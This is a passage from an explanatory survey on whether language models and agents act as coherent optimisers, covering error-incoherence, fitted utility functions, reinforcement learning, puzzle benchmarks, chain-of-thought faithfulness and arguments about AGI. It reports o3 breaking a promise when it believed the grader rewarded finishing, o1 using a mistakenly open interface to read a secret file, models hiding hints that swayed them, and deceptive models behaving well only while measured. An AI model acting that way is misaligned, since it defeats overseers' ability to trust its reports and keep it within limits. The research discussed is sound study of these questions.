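variance / bias² ∝ N^(α − β)

If α is larger than β, this ratio grows without limit, so error-incoherence approaches 1 even as total error approaches zero. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective faster than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

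That conclusion depends on what "variance" means. These transformers always chose the most probable digit, so the variation seems to come from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts. If a transformer always stopped a tenth of the way short of the bottom, and its starting points lay evenly around the bowl, its average finishing point would be exactly the bottom. Its error would then count as variance even though it was completely systematic.

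The researchers compare the experiment to training a mesa-optimiser, but the transformers need not have represented the function at all. The correct step depends only on the current position, so a transformer can use amortised optimisation, learning a direct mapping from positions to steps and applying it 2,048 times without comparing the heights of two points.

### The critique and the reply

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. The critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would count as incoherent because almost all its error is variance, yet it makes hardly any errors, so there is no reason to think it can't pursue a goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter adds that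 the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player would vary its moves.

The critic also thinks the paper emphasises the wrong results, because in most of its experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the experiment with the bowl, the smaller transformers' bias came from a lack of skill rather than a different aim, so it is weak evidence about misaligned goals. The critic's broadest objection is that none of this supports conclusions about superintelligence. A deceptive model, for instance, might behave well, with ordinary random errors, for as long as anyone was measuring it.

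The formula for multiple-choice questions strengthens this objection. A model that sabotaged a task in the same way on one attempt in ten, and completed the task correctly on the other nine, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, even though all its failures served the same goal.

One of the paper's researchers replied below the critique that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing, especially in the accompanying blog post, overstated the implications. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and clarifies that the measure concerns the composition of errors, not their number.

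In a later, longer reply, the researchers' side defended the paper by arguing that a model with a hidden goal would fail consistently, which the measure would record as bias. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the model would act on the goal. The researchers' side also argued that errors that vary between copies of a model and over time are less dangerous than a shared wrong goal, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The critic corrected the post after a commenter showed that it had exaggerated how often larger models were more consistent.

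The revised abstract still predicts that AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The paper describes an important exception. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Greater capability can shrink the first gap but not the second, so if a grader rewards the wrong behaviour, a more capable model will produce that behaviour more reliably. The late version of o3 studied by Højmark and colleagues is close to an example, since it broke its promise more often than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

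### The "measure zero" argument

Hägele and colleagues also give a general reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. The systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that they take up no volume in the space of possible systems, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so a system picked at random from that space has zero probability of being one of them.

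The critique's answer to this was written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English and systems that can do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers do not pick systems at random, so we can infer almost nothing about whether training will produce a property from the share of all possible systems that have it.

The researchers' side accepted this and said their point was that any interesting property, including optimising, takes work to train into a system. That is a much weaker claim than the phrase "measure zero" suggests. A system can also be useful or dangerous without being an exact optimiser, and the set of systems that are close to exact optimisers has a measure greater than zero.

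The remaining disagreement is about what AI companies' efforts will change. The critic notes that these companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods, which many people think requires coherent pursuit of goals. The researchers' side replied that this work reduces total error but does little to influence how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. Both claims can be true, and neither establishes whether bias or variance will shrink faster.

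### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied choices that have no right answer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt showed a language model two outcomes and asked it to reply with only "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the pairs likely to be most informative. The researchers presented each selected pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

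They then tested whether a utility function could account for the choices. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the outcome with the higher number is the preferred one. Since models do not always answer the same way, the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

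where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

They did this for 18 open and 5 proprietary models and compared the results with each model's MMLU score, so "scale" in this study mostly means general capability, not the number of parameters. Models with higher scores had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. These models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because 2 of the 8 possible sets of answers are cycles, but the largest models produced cycles in less than 1%.

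More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest gave the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings barely changed when the researchers translated or rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, or put long extracts of computer code first.

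Some models often chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt gives no option to do so. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, which they found made the utilities fit better. But a weak model might also answer "A" because it cannot make sense of the comparison. Its averaged choices would look random and so contain many cycles. Some of the trend could therefore come from models learning to understand the question rather than from values emerging.

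### Replications and criticism

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the test with choices that had consequences. They gave 20 models pairs of questions, most of them from the website Quora, and each model had to answer the question it chose. Cycles became rarer as models' scores on a general capability index rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Removing models that strongly favoured one position in the pair weakened the correlation to −0.60. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which chance could easily produce with 13 models.

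Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because choosing by position is inconsistent whatever the reason. That is fair for measuring consistency, but the smaller correlations are more relevant to whether models acquire values. The study still found definite preferences that training does not obviously explain. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task but not of a creative one, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

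A utility function that fits the tested outcomes may fail for slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with "value ladders". They took 100 of the outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, if a model prefers a treatment that eases a disease over a new park, it should also prefer a cure over the park. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a given outcome if no stronger version won less often than a weaker one. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

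| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. In this one family, consistency did not rise steadily with size. The test is strict because one small dip in six steps fails a ladder. If dips occurred independently at one step in twelve, only 59% of ladders would pass, so a score like that is compatible with preferences that are mostly in the right order. The test can also be too lenient. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of exactly half at every step and pass every ladder, but it would have no preferences by the measures of Mazeika and colleagues.

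In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything else a model does. They first confirmed that utility functions fit well, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version and low in the other.

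Judges who could not see which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred version in 76.8% of comparisons, so they had room to do better. Promising to fund something clearly harmful made the work worse. The models therefore reacted to consequences in the prompt, but their rankings did not predict how hard they would try.

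Preferences inferred from models' decisions may be more useful than stated preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from these choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

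Numerical judgements are a harder test than rankings because the sizes of the differences must also agree. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to swap the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise their answers. However, the models were estimating what a person wants, not choosing on their own behalf.

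### Why the two results are compatible

A model's preferences can become more consistent even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. In the earlier example, the larger model has higher error-incoherence, although its answers vary less. Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that have no correct ranking, so there is no bias to compare with the variance.

Fitting a utility function also hides much of the variation between attempts. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time. Two separate attempts will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But once the researchers average the attempts and record only which outcome the model chose more often, the result is always x, which a utility function can predict perfectly. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging makes errors more consistent for the same reason.

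The tasks differ as well. A model that replies "A" or "B" has few chances to go off course, while one that writes a long chain of thought or makes a series of software repairs has thousands. A model could express very stable opinions when choosing between two options and still lose track of what it was doing halfway through a long task.

Neither measure shows how a model computes its behaviour. A table with one stored score for each of the 500 outcomes would give perfectly transitive choices without predicting any consequences, just as the table for noughts and crosses plays perfectly without searching. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could use probes to recover the fitted utilities from the activity of larger models, but a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use.

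Their experiment on changing preferences is somewhat better evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same choices as a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. After training, its answers to open questions matched its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The open answers therefore seem to have changed along with the forced choices. Both might depend on one internal ranking, or the training might have changed two sets of habits at once.

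Error-incoherence can even be misleading, because a program that searches can have a higher value than one that does not. The chess policy network of Ruoss and colleagues is used without search and always plays its most probable move. It therefore repeats the same mistake whenever the same position occurs, and its error-incoherence is 0. A program that compares moves by playing out random continuations does search, but it may choose a different move each time, and then much of its error counts as variance.

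## Search in written reasoning and in agents

In one forward pass, a language model maps the text so far straight to the next token, much as a chess policy network maps a position to a move. A system built on such a model can still optimise directly by writing out options and checking them, by producing many answers and selecting one, or by acting, observing the result and revising.

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers with a sum of 17 and a product of 60. It might write that 8 and 9 give 72, that 6 and 11 give 66, and that 5 and 12 give 60, which is right. Each forward pass only picks a likely next token, but the text as a whole contains several options and a comparison of each with the objective. The model can do this because it reads its own text back, which also lets it compute more steps in sequence than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass.

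### Two uses of one reward model

Developers can use a reward model directly, to select from many answers, or amortise the selection through training. Let π(y) be the probability that a language model writes answer y, and r(y) the score that the reward model gives it. Best-of-n selection draws n answers and returns

y\* = argmax over y₁, …, y_n of r(y)

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal result of training is

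π\*(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r(y)/β)

For example, suppose 90% of a model's answers are poor (score 0), 9% are good (score 1) and 1% are excellent (score 2). The last row of the table uses β = 1/3.

| Method | Poor | Good | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Original model, best of 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 63% | 1.63 |
| Ideally trained model, one answer | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.46 |

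The trained model does nearly as well as best-of-n selection with a hundredth of the computation per question. If a programmer replaces the reward model, best-of-n selection uses the new one from the next answer on, while the trained model keeps writing the kind of answers the old one scored highly. Both systems will favor answers that r mistakenly scores highly.

Real training falls well short of the ideal. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with six reinforcement learning algorithms. They compared the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt with the share the original model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model's share was more than 40 percentage points lower with every algorithm. The comparison favours sampling because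 it assumes a perfect checker that can recognise a correct answer among the 256.

### Where backtracking comes from

Reasoning models often write words like "wait" and then check a step or try another approach. Many researchers concluded that the models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, so training strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including any checking.

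As with thoughts about reward, training can reinforce checking only if the model already does some, and models do seem to do some before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues took an original model, which had received no reinforcement learning, and drew 2,048 answers per question on the hardest problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The correct answers they selected tended to be long and to include reflection. The researchers also cite three other studies suggesting that reflection originates before reinforcement learning.

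A model can write words that sound like backtracking without carrying out a search. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that starts a puzzle sensibly, then writes the same sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" over and over without trying a new option or rejecting an old one.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that this kind of training adds no new reasoning abilities. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time, the chance is

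1 − (1 − p)^k

Trained models scored higher when k was 1, but the original models outperformed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its trained version by about 9% at k = 128.

A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt, and the trained model can solve 60, each with a 70% chance. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 4 on average and the trained model solves 42. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves 80 and the trained model solves 60. In one of the real training runs, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

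Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning for 25 problems that the original model rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing almost never works because the code must pass a set of tests. They also found that the trained models' answers were ones the original model was already likely to write. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k.

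Yue and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters with fairly short training, and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training problems come in a suitable order. This fits the proof by Yang and colleagues, in which an agent learned complete tree search only after moving from one-level to two-level trees.

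On long tasks, it is also harder to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 1,000-step proof about once in 10^46 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 37% of the time. For practical purposes, the model can then do something it could not do before, even though training taught it no new kind of step. Pass@k with k in the hundreds would not reveal this, because the original model would fail the whole proof even though it could already do each kind of step.

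### Apple's puzzles

Another dispute from 2025 is about how far written reasoning can go. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves n disks from one peg to another, using a third, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one;
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers in a row must swap sides;
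- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The models solved puzzles, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, even when both kinds had the same total token budget. This is some evidence against extending the conclusion of Yue and colleagues to every task, though the paired models may differ in more than reinforcement learning.

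Both reasoning and non-reasoning models scored zero on large puzzles. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, and at about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, which take 511 moves. He suggests that they chose to cut long lists short, and cites an output that includes such a statement. This can't be the whole explanation, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255. *Limits of Emergent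 Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that a 30,000-token budget cut off no answers, and concluded that token limits were not the main problem.

Lawsen's second objection is correct. The River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and the models received zero for not solving them. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for k people can carry N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so a boat for three can carry at most five pairs. The Apple researchers later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. Accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which need only 11 trips, so the unsolvable puzzles did not cause the collapse.

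Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. This shows that they could state the method, but they may have remembered the program, which is a textbook exercise.

### A collapse without a change of method

An abrupt collapse in accuracy could mean that a shortcut has stopped working, or that the model is following a correct method with occasional slips. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so a model that makes each move correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake solves the puzzle with probability p^(2^n − 1).

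| Disks | Moves | Solved if p = 99% | Solved if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. It labelled ten disks in random order, so a memorised list of moves would be useless, and asked models for only the first part of the solution. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell roughly as it would if small random errors accumulated.

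Sinha, Arun and colleagues removed the need for planning altogether. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words, and asked for a running total. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps in a single turn. R1, which reasons in writing, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. At a constant accuracy of p per step, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is

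H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is 69 steps for 99% and 693 for 99.9%. In practice, the models without written reasoning became less accurate as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Larger models had the same problem, while reasoning models did not.

These findings weaken Tower of Hanoi as evidence about search. Once a player knows the standard method, every move follows from the rule, so the puzzle mostly tests execution. River Crossing requires choosing between possible trips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four trips with three pairs, although it made around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. An occasional slip over many moves does not explain such an early failure. The model may have searched badly or, as the Apple researchers suggest, it may have seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

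Systems can also work around unreliable steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system built from language models completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million steps. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) describes a model that labeled a puzzle impossible when it could only write text, then solved it with tools.

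### How later models do

Models from late 2025 could solve harder versions of such puzzles, but their accuracy still collapsed as difficulty increased. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of its cases and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, and both remained fairly stable on River Crossing. But doing well on one puzzle did not ensure doing well on another. GPT-5 Pro was the best at logic formulas but failed on Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty, which DeepSeek V3.2 solved.

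Utsho and colleagues assume that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so they take abrupt failure as a sign of heuristics. The table above shows why that inference doesn't hold for Tower of Hanoi, and their own formula for the puzzle predicts a sharp collapse from small errors.

The drop in effort near the limit also persisted for a while. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 used an average of 21,926 tokens on the medium version of a puzzle called Mosaic but only 8,904 on the hard version, which it never solved. On another puzzle, Keen, its average rose from 13,840 tokens to 40,030, and it still failed every hard case. Stopping early is therefore part of the problem on only some puzzles. More reasoning can greatly improve the same model's results. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning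 setting as it did with no reasoning.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, July 2026) that the Apple results came from a quirk of training, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The most recent figures show large but uneven progress. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 three leading models solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of its benchmarks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the very hard sudokus in one benchmark and all the hard puzzles in a sudoku variant called Snowflake, but only 26% of large mazes that asked for a shortest path.

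Davis and colleagues' network has 800,000 parameters and solved 99.999% of 422,786 of those very hard sudokus. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell and learns to delete the impossible ones. When it can delete no more, the surrounding program fills in a cell with the network's best guess and continues, starting again if a contradiction appears. More training improved the deletions and shortened this search by orders of magnitude, so the researchers could replace some of the direct optimisation with amortised optimisation within one system. The small network's success also shows that the general models' failures do not come from a lack of parameters.

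### Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

A chain of thought that lists and rejects options is evidence of search only if the model uses what it writes. Quanta Magazine describes several reasons to doubt that models do. In a 2024 study from New York University, models sometimes did as well with a row of dots as with a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in leading open models had minimal causal effect on answers to mathematics questions.

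Models' written reasoning also leaves out things that affected their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, which often failed to mention them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that a written rationale is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model reached its answer.

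These results show that people should not read a chain of thought as a transcript of the model's reasoning, but it may still help the model reach its answer. If up to 60% of steps hardly matter, at least 40% do. Deleting a step to test its effect can also underestimate its value. Removing a check that found no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but the model would need that check on an attempt that contained a mistake.

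The row of dots gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but unlike written intermediate steps, the dots do not carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The theory of fixed-depth networks therefore implies that a model could not use them for a long search in which each step depends on the previous one.

The best test resembles activation patching. Researchers would change one intermediate result, such as the score of an option the model has just rejected, and see whether the model returns to that option. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test by inserting wrong totals into a model's record. The model's later steps became less accurate, so it was using the record.

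Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". On this view, the written text makes a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and its literal meaning matters little. He places the process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. This could explain why wrong traces sometimes do no harm, but it less easily explains tasks such as the running total, where the model must carry forward an exact value that no training text contains.

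### Agents that act and revise

An agent can test its options by acting on its environment. A coding agent, for example, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. This feedback provides part of the evaluation, so the agent doesn't need to predict every consequence in advance.

To search well in this way, an agent must form good hypotheses and pursue or drop them at the right time. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, places agents in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, in an analysis of 160 runs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models had nearly opposite weaknesses. In one game, Opus settled on a false theory about a timer and spent its opening moves clicking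 on things to fit that theory. In another, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but went on considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and never acted on its discovery. Newer models have since replaced both.

There is a little evidence about what happens inside such agents. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) skipped individual layers of language models at different points in multi-step tasks. Skipping a layer in the first turn had mostly local effects. By the fourth turn, the effects extended through much of the network, and more layers produced changes that opposed the existing activity. Cui and Luo call these opposing changes correction. They might reflect revised plans, but later turns also have longer inputs, and a change that opposes existing activity need not mean that the model has rejected an option.

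### A proof and paid work

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, it did so in one shot. Bubeck said the model reasoned in its chain of thought and did not use the proof checker Lean.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

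Nobody had solved the problem before, so the system could not have memorised the proof. The proof is also strong evidence against the idea that these models have only rules fitted to familiar questions, unless such rules can combine into long and correct new arguments. The freelance results extend this evidence to work with many stages, because a system that lost track after a few steps would seldom satisfy a client.

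Neither result shows how the systems did it. The model may have compared many approaches to the unit distance problem, or it may have learned in training what to try and gone almost directly to an approach that worked. Its chain of thought might help to distinguish these, but OpenAI published only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year reflects changes in models, training, computation at the time of use and surrounding software, without separating their effects.

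Successful systems may also still use shortcuts, since a model could find a correct proof with rules of thumb that would mislead it on another problem. Fable 5.2 still failed more than half of the freelance projects. Researchers would learn more about its shortcuts from those failures than from its overall score, particularly if small changes to a project turned success into failure.

### Goals in the prompt and goals that persist

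An agent that completes a week-long freelance project is goal-directed for that week. It gets around obstacles and may compare plans by how well they serve the client. If the next client wants the opposite result, the agent will work just as hard for that. It resembles the board-game planner of Collins and colleagues in this way, but its tasks are much longer. Better performance on freelance projects is evidence that a system can pursue the goals people give it, but little evidence of whether it has any of its own.

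A goal can also outlast a task without being part of the network. Many agents keep notes for later sessions. If an agent writes "keep the website's costs down" in a file and reads the file every morning, it will pursue that goal for months, but it would stop if someone deleted the file.

Researchers could look for a goal in an agent's parameters by clearing all its notes and giving copies of it many unrelated tasks from users with conflicting aims. Each task would include an opportunity to bring about some other outcome, such as keeping a particular model in service, that would make the result slightly worse for the user. If the copies kept choosing the same outcome against their instructions, the agent would have a goal that persists between tasks, whereas if they took only the opportunities their instructions supported, it would be following its prompts. Reward-seeking in the late version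 of o3 is the closest example so far, since it affected the model's choices wherever the model believed a grader had a preference.

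## Arguments about the limit of capability and forecasts of near-term AGI

Experiments cannot test a system that nobody has built, so people who expect AGI soon also reason about what any very capable system would have to be like. Some assume unlimited computation and argue from there, while others argue from the difficulty of the tasks or the disadvantages of inconsistent preferences.

### Unlimited computation

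The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who brought the contrast between direct and amortised optimisation into AI safety in 2022, considered what each would achieve with unlimited computation. His argument has three premises:

1. A direct optimiser can examine more options when it has more computation, so its answer approaches the best one by its objective.
2. An amortised optimiser learns from a dataset, so with more computation its answers approach those of a perfect model of that dataset.
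3. A perfect model of a dataset gives excellent answers only if the dataset makes them likely.

A direct optimiser can therefore end up far from anything it did before, while an amortised one stays close to its data. Millidge's example is a request for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training text contains no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain. A better model of that text would write more realistic guesses, but not the solution.

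Imitation can produce a somewhat more capable model than this example suggests. Suppose many engineers each answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and their wrong answers are all different. The right answer is then the most common one in the data, so a model that always gives the most probable answer will be right more often than any of the engineers. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer.

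The main reply to Millidge is that reinforcement learning generates new data. The ideal round of training described earlier multiplies the probability of an answer y by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)/β), where r is its score and β the strength of the penalty. If each round starts from the model that the last one produced, then after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(T r(y)/β)

As T grows, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer that had any probability at the start. With β = 1, if an answer scores one point more than the usual one, its odds against the usual answer grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round. If those odds start at one to a million, it becomes the more likely answer after 14 rounds.

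The formula applies only if training finds the answer. If a model writes the answer once in a million attempts, it will need about a million attempts before training can reinforce it. Progress in stages is easier. If people's best designs for a machine part score 70 out of 100, a model trained on them might occasionally produce a 72. Training makes such designs common, and variations on them might score 75. The limit then depends on what the system can discover and what the grader can recognise, rather than on what people have already written.

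Part of Millidge's argument still holds despite this reply. The trained network still amortises, so its answers in unfamiliar situations depend on how well it generalises from its training. KataGo generated its own training games and surpassed every human player, yet it misjudged rings of stones that rarely appeared in those games.

The premise about direct optimisers also assumes an accurate model of the world and enough computation. If a planner's map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the planner may choose a route across it, however long it computes. Real computation is also finite. With 30 options at every step, an exhaustive search needs about 900 times (30 × 30) as much computation to look two steps further ahead.

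Millidge expects near-term AGI to be a mainly amortised hybrid, though he says he is very uncertain. His reasons are that amortisation saves much computation, that people seem to work this way, and that planning works poorly when there are many possible actions, chance events or hidden information. He also thought that powerful search would be hard to fit inside a network with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence. The Sokoban network shows what recurrence can add, and the transformer constructions show that a few layers can represent long look-ahead, but neither demonstrates powerful general search inside a language model. Written reasoning avoids the limit of a fixed number of layers, and Millidge had already described it as a basic form of direct optimisation.

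In an online discussion of the idea, one commenter objected that amortisation is just one of the tools an optimiser can use, and gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of a game and then searches with it. This makes the phrase "mainly amortised" ambiguous, because a system could use 99% of its computation for learned guesses and 1% for comparing plans, and the comparison may still decide every important action.

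### Hard problems and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a system's internal mechanism matters much less. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue roughly that a hard problem in new circumstances contains obstacles nobody prepared the solver for, so a system that solves such problems reliably must respond to each obstacle in a way that leads back towards the solution. In their view, such a system is steering towards an outcome, whether it compares explicit plans or combines a million learned rules.

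One of their examples is a security test of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model had to break into a server and read a secret file, but the server had failed to start. It explored the network, found an interface the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the file.

The noughts-and-crosses table supports part of this argument, because its behaviour reliably serves one outcome without any search. But someone worked out every row of the table in advance, and nobody can do that for problems no one has seen. A system that solves new problems has to do some of the work when they arise. General heuristics might be enough for that. A system with thousands of rules like "if a server doesn't respond, check whether it is running" could get around many obstacles without comparing whole plans.

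Steering within a task also does not imply a goal that lasts beyond it. The model was trying to read the file because its instructions told it to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for lasting goals separately, on the grounds that training rewards success without letting developers choose what the system comes to want. Someone can accept that solving hard problems takes steering and still doubt that it will serve the same end in every task.

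### The money pump

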